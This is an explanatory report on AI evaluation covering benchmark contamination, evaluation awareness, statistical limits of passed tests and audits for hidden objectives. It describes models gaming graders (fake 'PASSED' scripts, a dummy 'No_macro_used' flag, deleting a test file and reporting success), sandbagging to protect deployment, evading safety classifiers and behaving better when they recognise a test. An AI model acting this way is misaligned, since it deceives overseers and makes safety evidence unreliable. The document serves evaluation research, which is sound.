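A developer can test for this by starting with two copies of a model. One copy trains on tasks like those in the test, and the other gets the same amount of unrelated training. Both then take the test, along with a set of tasks that need the same skill in a different form. The developer should choose those other tasks before the training starts, to avoid picking whichever ones happen to improve. A rough measure is

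carry-over = advantage on the other tasks / advantage on the test

Suppose the copy with practice leads by 20 points on the test. If it also leads by 15 points on the other tasks, three quarters of the gain has carried over. If it leads by only 2 points on those tasks, most of the gain is specific to the test. The ratio is approximate, since a point may be harder to gain on one test than on another.

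Singh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with conversations from Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned models on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. This limits what the experiment shows about the leaderboard, but the gain on ArenaHard still mostly failed to carry over to other tasks.

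Outsiders can rarely retrain a developer's model, but they can vary the tasks. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) recommends choosing changes before the test that leave the required skill the same, such as new names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause. The evaluator then reports the scores on both the original and altered questions. If scores drop by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the model relied on a familiar pattern.

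### Copied answers and fooled scoring programs

A model that can use tools may find the answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a repair of that benchmark, reports that one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds, so copying had gained it at most 114 of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

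Blocking the internet does not always keep a model from finding the answer. The files for some tasks included the project's later history, which contained the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) proposes running the same tasks with and without this history and comparing the scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the history.

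Angulo and colleagues count copying as contamination because the model acquires the answer. They treat tampering with the scoring as a separate problem because it needs different safeguards. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the scoring program in the same workspace that the model had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". More subtly, some models that could not download a software library built a fake one outside the code they submitted. Their solutions passed in the model's own workspace but failed in a clean copy.

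Two simple checks can catch a badly broken scoring program. For every task, the evaluator submits the known correct solution, which should pass, and an empty solution, which should fail. The repaired benchmark passed both checks on all 642 remaining tasks. Dan and colleagues also grade every solution in a clean workspace and block all network access except the connection to the model. They still have to search the submitted code for forgeries, and their safeguards don't prevent a model from reproducing fixes from its training data.

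A test of web research must give the model access to the web, where it may find the test's answers. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark and obtained answers to it. In a set-up where one copy of the model directs several others, an improved check found 11 "unintended solutions". Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The model still answered eight correctly, so its score fell by three questions, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. In the best set-up with a single copy, Anthropic found three more cases than before and marked them wrong without a rerun, lowering the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

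The 11 cases include every kind of unintended solution, so the number doesn't measure how often the model recognised the benchmark. The correction is much smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points either way, and it hardly affects the claim that Opus 4.6 is good at finding information online. Anthropic's first check missed these cases, which is more worrying. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, even if it never looks for the answers.

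### What each remedy can rule out

Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set, which many people regard as the cure for contamination, prevents only one of five kinds, in which the questions themselves get into the training data. A private medical exam based on published case reports is still vulnerable, because the reports may be in the model's training data. Asking a model to predict a discovery doesn't test prediction if its training data describes the discovery. The other two kinds are question patterns familiar from training and answers that the model finds during the test.

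| Remedy | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on the questions, as long as they stay private | Knowledge of the source material, practice on similar tasks, or selection by repeated testing |
| Fresh questions, written after training ended | Memory of those questions and their answers; luck in selection, if the developer has already chosen the version | Practice on the same type of question, or answers found during the test |
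| Canary string, a unique marker in the test files that helps developers filter them out | Accidental training on marked copies, if the developer filters properly | Training on copies or discussions without the marker, or deliberate training |
| Transcript review | Visible copying or tampering in the runs reviewed | Memory from training, or cheating that leaves no visible trace |
| Rewritten items | Dependence on the original wording, names or numbers | Practice on the general type of task, or a change in difficulty caused by the rewriting |

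A private test set also becomes less private with use, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to the developer. Fresh questions avoid this problem at first, but evaluators have to keep replacing them because developers may train later models on them.

How many leaks a transcript review catches depends on the reviewer. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic had another model read every transcript from runs with web access. Staff then checked the transcripts it flagged and marked answers wrong where they confirmed a leak. A later version of the check found three leaks that the first had missed.

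Rewriting works well only if evaluators can make a new question equivalent to the old one. A web summary also called *Benchmark Contamination* describes two examples from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the questions in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, had appeared in the training data, so Anthropic wrote 100 new versions. All the models did slightly better on these, which suggests that memorization had not raised the original scores much, unless the new questions were easier. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not easily create equivalent questions.

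Statistical tools that try to detect contamination from a model's outputs cannot yet replace these remedies. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), existing methods solved only 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60 per cent. *Cross-Context Verification* suggests giving a model the same problem in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will come out the same each time. However, a model that hasn't memorised the solution might also repeat itself if the problem has one obvious fix.

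Evaluators therefore often cannot tell whether a model has seen a test, so Angulo and colleagues want them to be able to report "unknown" for each kind of contamination. One kind occurs when a model finds answers during the test. Whether this happens depends on the model, tools and run, so the benchmark's maker cannot rule it out in advance. The evaluator has to check for it and report the result with every score. None of the 41 documents that Angulo and colleagues reviewed covered all five kinds of contamination.

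## Checking whether the model behaves differently when tested

Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp and went looking for its answers. A model can also recognise a test that has no answers to find. Possible clues include an invented company name, a user who announces a terrible plan in the second message, or a password left where an agent is sure to find it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. Recognition here means that the model's outputs or internal activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

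An evaluator needs to know whether the model recognises the test, whether its output mentions this, and whether recognising the test changes its behaviour. These are separate questions, because a model's output may mention that a request looks like a test but otherwise be the same as it would have been, or the model may change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave better. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's model Muse Spark by Apollo, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. In its reasoning, the model mentioned Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that tempt a model to misbehave. It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to protect its deployment.

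If a model behaves better in the tests it recognises, its results overstate how safe it is in use. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same everywhere does not cause this problem.

### How training could produce it

Reinforcement learning resembles a long series of tests, and any clue about the scoring can help a model score higher. Training may therefore favour models that pick up such clues, even if no developer intends it.

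Anthropic describes two possible examples from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. In one, the task was to change a document without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", which did nothing in the program. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. At that point in the task, the tool produced phrases such as "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

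In the other example, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. For about a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading. The instructions said most of the reward depended on the five tests, so the model had an obvious reason to expect a grader. Anthropic calls such cases rare. It did not check whether the internal references to grading influenced what the model did.

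Developers may not be able to prevent this by filtering out training examples in which the model mentions a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers had filtered out every example that mentioned evaluation, but the model still mentioned it more often as training went on. The speaker expects the same to happen to anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

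Published text is another likely cause. Researchers write papers and forum posts about their tests, often including complete scenarios, and later models are pretrained on them. Muse Spark named Apollo and METR, so it had almost certainly learned about them somewhere.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models sort 500 conversations into tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold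 increase in size raised them by about 0.07.

Much of this skill came from recognizing a prompt's format. Nayan and colleagues tried another set of 5,733 prompts, in which real users sometimes wrote in the style of a benchmark and tests sometimes looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

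Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests the possibility, so a model that answers correctly may not have considered it while doing the task. Evaluators therefore look for spontaneous remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, usually by having another model read it. This takes little effort, and developers commonly report the results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model.

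Asking a model after the interaction whether it was being tested can show the opposite trend from counting the spontaneous remarks about testing in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who only read the reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

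A model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it. To detect this, researchers use white-box evidence, which comes from the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. They can build a probe from pairs of prompts that differ only in that one says "this is a test". The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations on a new prompt point in that direction. Anthropic built such a probe for Mythos Preview and found that it was noisy and that its readings agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer's.

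Donnelly and colleagues made a positive control for these tools. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The researchers could then tell from the symbol which prompts the model had recognised as tests. They tried ten probes, 22 versions of a tool that translates activations into likely words, and a model that answers questions about another model's activations. They had built all of these on the original model, so the tools contained no information about the symbol's meaning. None of them could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

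The control also has a weakness, since the model seems to add the symbol based on whether a prompt looks like an exam question. In the main set-up, it marked 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and about 15 per cent of a collection of real conversations. The experiment is therefore better evidence about capability tests than about staged safety scenarios.

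Nayan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their probes only had to identify which group a prompt came from. The probes scored above 0.98 at separating test prompts from others, even after rewording that pushed the models' own answers below chance. But activations can contain that information without the model using it, and it is harder to predict what a model will do with it in a particular case.

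### The figures for Claude models

Anthropic tests its new models in automated audits, in which another AI system puts the model through staged scenarios. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned testing. It then applied the activation verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and had a language model judge whether the resulting description referred to an evaluation. The model showed no sign of awareness of being tested on 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs on 9.4 per cent, and awareness on 7.6 per cent, mostly without saying so. About 29 per cent of conversations contained some unspoken awareness.

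For comparison, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3 per cent) showed any sign that the model thought it was being tested, so the method does not find such signs everywhere. However, the sessions were mostly routine, and Anthropic accepts that real situations with higher stakes might also look like tests to the model.

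One of the staged scenarios cast the model as a shopping assistant for an illegal market, where a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation in its replies, while the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Refusing is also the right response in real use, so unspoken recognition of a test does not by itself make good behaviour suspect. That depends on whether the model would have refused without recognising the test.

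Seven months later Anthropic reported a figure of 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the definitions from the system card, and they differ from the earlier ones in almost every respect:

| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share reported | 29% | 43% |
| Share of what | Conversations, with several possible in one audit | Audit transcripts |
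| What counts | Any unspoken sign of awareness | Awareness linked to a specific choice or action |
| How Anthropic measured it | Verbalizer descriptions, judged turn by turn | A review with interpretability tools, then a score from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting |

The two figures can't show that awareness rose by half, because they were measured differently. The newer definition of awareness is stricter, which should lower the percentage, but a whole transcript offers more chances to find awareness than a single conversation within it, which should raise the percentage. More than half of Mythos Preview's full transcripts contained some unspoken awareness, partly because some audits ended with an open discussion of the test.

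Anthropic's scores for its other recent models are a better comparison because they use the newer definition. Opus 5 scored 32 per cent, Mythos 5.1 scored 35 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 36 per cent. If Anthropic used the same scenarios for all four models, Mythos 5.2 scored clearly higher than the other three.

cheema's main objection is that the card barely estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A "substantive choice" might be to refuse a harmful request that the model would otherwise have helped with. It might also be to help with a request because nobody could really come to harm, or to add a warning that makes little difference. A safety claim would be too optimistic in the first case and too pessimistic in the second. cheema argues that the aim should be evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it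 believes someone is testing it. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR had named evaluation awareness as its main concern with Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, according to the post about Muse Spark. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

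### Does recognition change behaviour?

Steering can show whether recognising a test causes a model to behave differently. Researchers find the direction in the model's activations that is associated with recognising a test, then subtract some of it while the model works. If the model then behaves worse, the recognition was probably helping to keep its behaviour good.

Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview with three directions, representing awareness of a test, awareness of monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each at about a tenth of the activations' typical strength, roughly the most it could subtract without making the model produce odd text. Because any change to the activations might change behaviour, Anthropic also tried directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train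 leaving it.

With the awareness directions suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even after steering, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

This is good evidence that recognising tests accounted for some of the early model's good behaviour, but poor evidence of how much. Steering reduced awareness without eliminating it, so the full effect may be larger. But the directions may also represent something like general caution, and suppressing that would make behaviour worse for a different reason. *where we are on evaluation awareness* goes too far in stating that white-box methods caught Mythos "recognizing tests and adjusting behavior" without a trace in its reasoning, because Anthropic saw no obvious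 difference in safety scores between the scenarios that provoked the most unspoken awareness and the rest.

Evaluators without access to activations can change the prompt instead. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run two days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2. peralice ran a honeypot task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

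peralice calls the work "very tentative". It took a couple of days and used one honeypot, and peralice had picked the line because it was the most telling of the changes in an earlier experiment. The post's original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", and peralice changed it after a reader's comment. The line may also have worked as a hint. A model that reads that someone is measuring its behaviour might conclude that this user dislikes shortcuts, whether or not it had wondered about a test. A third version of the prompt, asking for an honest solution without mentioning a benchmark, would help to separate the two explanations.

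peralice's other findings are still a reason to take the result seriously. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaws. peralice had the impression that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, its low cheating rate on honeypots makes it look more honest than it is on other tasks.

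Studies of open models mostly find smaller or less consistent effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in their original form and in four other framings. Of the 140 comparisons with the original, 21 showed a statistically significant change. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. This fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, a pattern that worries evaluators, but it also fell to 12.2 per cent when the prompt said that the situation was real. On average, then, both statements made the models more careful by almost the same amount.

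Averages can hide large effects in single models, and a hypothetical framing raised one model's compliance by 30 points. The scoring method also matters. When Nayan and colleagues searched the answers for key words instead of having a language model judge them, they found only one significant change out of 140. They also ran 2,587 pairs of prompts on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, describing each task once as real and once as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 per cent when the task was described as hypothetical, but the model still helped only about 11 per cent of the time, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

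The 2025 study *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steered open models towards and away from test awareness. It warns that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the consequences seem unreal, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the study's effects differed in both size and direction from model to model.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. However, Schoen and colleagues found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. A model's remarks about a test may be a poor guide to what influences its behavior. In 32,000 runs on six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals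 more reliably than remarks in the reasoning did, although this is only a correlation.

These results don't support a general correction that an evaluator could subtract from every safety score. The evaluator has to measure the effect on the model in question, by running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test:

gap = rate of harm when the prompt looks like real use − rate of harm when it looks like a test

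A positive gap means that ordinary tests make the model look safer than it is. Nayan and colleagues use the absolute size of this gap as their main measure, but also report its direction. To check for noise, they ran harmless requests through the same procedure twice and found an average difference of only 0.14 percentage points.

### How much a pass is worth

An evaluator can work out how much recognition weakens a good result even without knowing the exact gap. Suppose a safe model passes a test 98 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 30 per cent of the time. A pass is then about 3.3 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, a figure called the likelihood ratio (0.98 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3). After a pass, someone who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should put the chance that it is safe at 77 per cent.

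Now suppose that the unsafe model recognises half the tests and behaves like the safe one in those. It passes 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 30 = 64 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 0.98 / 0.64 ≈ 1.5, and the chance that the model is safe rises only to 60 per cent. If s and u are the two pass rates and r is the share of tests that the unsafe model recognises, then

likelihood ratio = s / (rs + (1 − r)u)

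When the unsafe model recognises every test, r is 1, the ratio is 1, and a pass is no evidence at all.

More tests help only if the model might recognise some of them and miss others. If it has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each test, ten passes in a row favour safety by about 70 to 1. But tests from one evaluator often share a style, so a model may recognise all of them or none. If both are equally likely, the ratio cannot exceed 2 to 1, however many tests the model passes.

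A failed test is still evidence that the model is unsafe. The safe model fails 2 per cent of the time, and the unsafe one fails 70 per cent of the time without test recognition and 36 per cent with it. Recognition therefore reduces how much likelier the unsafe model is to fail than the safe one from 35 times to 18 times. Evaluation awareness of this kind mainly weakens the case for safety, and a test that finds a fault keeps most of its value.

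### A limit on what behaviour can prove

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published a theorem in February about the extreme case, in which a test cannot separate two models at all. Let H be the set of all possible interactions with a model, and let E be a test that can produce only some of them, the set H_E. Let z be anything the model can observe that correlates with being in a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

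1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in H_E, which is finite.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour can depend on z.
3. At least two possible models behave identically throughout H_E and differently somewhere outside it.

It follows that no analysis of behaviour in test E can identify which of those two models the evaluator has. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

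The proof compares the probability of each transcript under the two models. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's responses, averaged over the possible values of z. The evaluator follows the same procedure for both models, and by assumption both models have the same probability of each response in every situation the test can reach. Every transcript is therefore equally likely from either model. Since any verdict depends only on the transcripts, both models have the same chance of passing, however many times the test is repeated.

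Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid where some squares are lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the safe bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another has only learned to follow guardrails. A third counts the guardrails, takes the bridge when there are many, and otherwise cuts through the lava to save time. All three pass the test, but in use half of the layouts have no guardrails, and only the first agent is safe there. The agent that follows guardrails isn't trying to fool anyone, but the theorem still applies to it. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when it did not.

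The theorem depends mainly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. In a sense the theorem restates Goodman's point that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalisations, and it would hold for missiles too. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason to expect a model's behaviour to differ specifically between tests and use. More varied tests of a missile gradually cover more of the conditions that matter, but if a model recognises tests, new scenarios may all show only how it behaves when tested.

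The theorem shows that a conditionally safe model is possible, but not how likely one is. An evaluator with good reason to think such models are rare can still learn something when a model passes a test. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and accepts that behavioural tests find real faults and measure compliance within the situations they cover.

### Evidence that the theorem leaves open

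The theorem doesn't cover white-box evidence, since two models that behave identically in a test may differ internally. In principle, activations could reveal that a model is checking for guardrails. The positive control by Donnelly and colleagues is a reason not to rely on such evidence yet, at least for deciding whether a model recognised a particular test.

Evaluators can also make tests that a model cannot tell from use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour can then differ. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, measured in natural units (nats), with the two equally common. Then for any kind of behaviour,

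difference between its rates in tests and in use ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the model's only clue to whether it is being tested is a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. Then I, the information the model has about whether it is being tested, is about 0.02, and the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points between testing and ordinary use. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 86 points, which rules out little. If the model has no such information, it must behave the same way in both settings.

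Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, reports having made some that models could not distinguish from real use. Ivanov thinks it is acceptable for a model to always suspect a test, as long as it is equally suspicious in real use. This agrees with the formula, in which only the difference counts. But an evaluator has to establish that the model cannot tell the two apart, and a model's poor performance when asked to sort tests from real conversations is weak evidence of that. As with any claim that a model lacks an ability, the evaluator needs to make a serious attempt to elicit it.

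With records of real use, evaluators don't have to infer from tests how a model behaves in the kinds of use that the records cover. Anthropic's comparison with 465 coding sessions is a small example. But any harm in the records has already happened, and a new model has no records before its release. Evaluators can partly get around this by having the new model continue a recorded session from an older one. Anthropic did this with transcripts from its coding tool to test Mythos Preview for destructive actions. The start of such a session is as realistic as a test can be, but once the new model does something that the old one did not, the evaluator has to simulate what happens next, and the simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

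## Arguing from passed tests to a claim of safety

A developer can show that a model can do a task by having it do the task, but no single demonstration can show that the model will not cause harm. A safety claim covers everything the model will do after release, including with users and in situations the developer has not yet encountered, and one serious failure may be enough to refute it. When the developer makes the claim, most of its evidence comes from occasions on which nothing went wrong, so it needs to explain why those occasions predict how the model will behave after release.

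### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a model causes some harm at a rate of p per use. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If people then use the model 10 million times, it could fail 10,000 times without contradicting the test. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test alone cannot show that. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

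The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 60 scenarios and rewords each one 50 times, there are 3,000 trials, but the rewordings may add almost no information. With only 60 independent trials, the upper limit is about 5 per cent.

Some known misbehaviour is so rare that a test of this size would probably miss it. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 trials on average, a test with 3,000 trials has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

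The number of failures in use also depends on how often users make harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real messages that contain such requests. Its example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 98 per cent of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 85 per cent of its requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were also over 100 times as common as those about self-harm. By this formula, the model would comply with about one self-harm request and 900 requests for sexual content in every 100,000 messages. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The calculation assumes that the model refuses real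 requests as often as the benchmark's, and it ignores how much harm each answer does. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between degrees of harm.

Running more trials does not reveal a harm that the test leaves out. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for known risks, using triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they did not cover.

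### Good behaviour that did not carry over

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model would act. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent working at that company would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a folder of deployment instructions and an email about the new version. It would have to notice the relevant facts for itself, and it could take many actions that nobody had listed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

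An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), produced such a gap in an experiment. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

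The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using conversations like those in a chat window. The model behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where it used tools to take a series of actions. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked. More varied safety training reduced the problem, and so did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, also helped. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to much other misbehaviour.

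Because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, the study does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, states that small changes to the company's normal training have not readily produced consistent or subtle misbehaviour. It adds that Mythos Preview is much more capable than the models in the study, which makes that result less reassuring.

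Developers have also found such gaps by using their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Anthropic similarly found the most concerning early behaviour of Mythos Preview during complex internal work rather than in its tests.

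Yu and colleagues point out that some risks, such as herding and the amplification of bias, arise only when models interact. An agent that rarely cheats alone might also start to cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. A clean record over 3,000 single-agent trials puts an upper limit on how often the agent cheats alone, but it is weak evidence about how the same agent behaves in a team, even if the model, tools and tasks are identical.

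### When a test has guided training

A developer that finds a fault will normally try to train it away and then repeat the test. The second result is weaker evidence than the first. Suppose 100 versions of a model fail a safety test and are trained further until they all pass. In 60 of them, the training has removed the cause of the problem, while the other 40 have only learned what to do in situations like those in the test. The result cannot distinguish the two groups, because all 100 pass.

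A test that the developer has held back can still help distinguish repaired versions from unrepaired ones that passed the earlier test. If 100 versions passed the earlier test but only 60 had been repaired, a passing version had a 60 per cent chance of being repaired. If all 60 repaired versions and 30 per cent of the other 40 also pass the held-back test, 72 versions pass, and that chance rises to 83 per cent. If engineers then study the failures and train the model on similar scenarios, the held-back test gradually loses its value too.

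Anthropic describes an arrangement of this kind, modelled on how machine learning researchers divide data. It does not train models against its audits or its monitoring of training and use. When an audit or monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to try out remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source, different from both the test and the audits or monitoring.

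For example, when pilot users found early versions of Mythos Preview taking destructive shortcuts and giving themselves extra permissions, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It deliberately made these tasks different from its tests and from the settings in which the behaviour had appeared. If later versions behaved better in those settings, they had generalised from different ones. The tasks also gave no reward for finishing the job, because such a reward might have encouraged the model to misbehave less visibly.

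The separation is incomplete, because Anthropic's engineers know what the held-back checks have found and act on it. A technical error also gave the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but it judges that the overall risk of the model having overfitted to its alignment tests is low.

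### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Behavioural tests can miss a bad goal if the model has learned to conceal it. As with sandbagging, researchers can check their methods on a model whose hidden goal they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users.

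They first invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to give revealing answers, and applying sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

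The audit shows that a skilled team can uncover a concealed objective, but it probably makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. The training data contained documents that described the biases, so a team could find those documents by searching for the right words. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would contain no such documents. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. The audit involved only four teams and one model, so it cannot give a success rate for audits in general.

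### Building a small safety case

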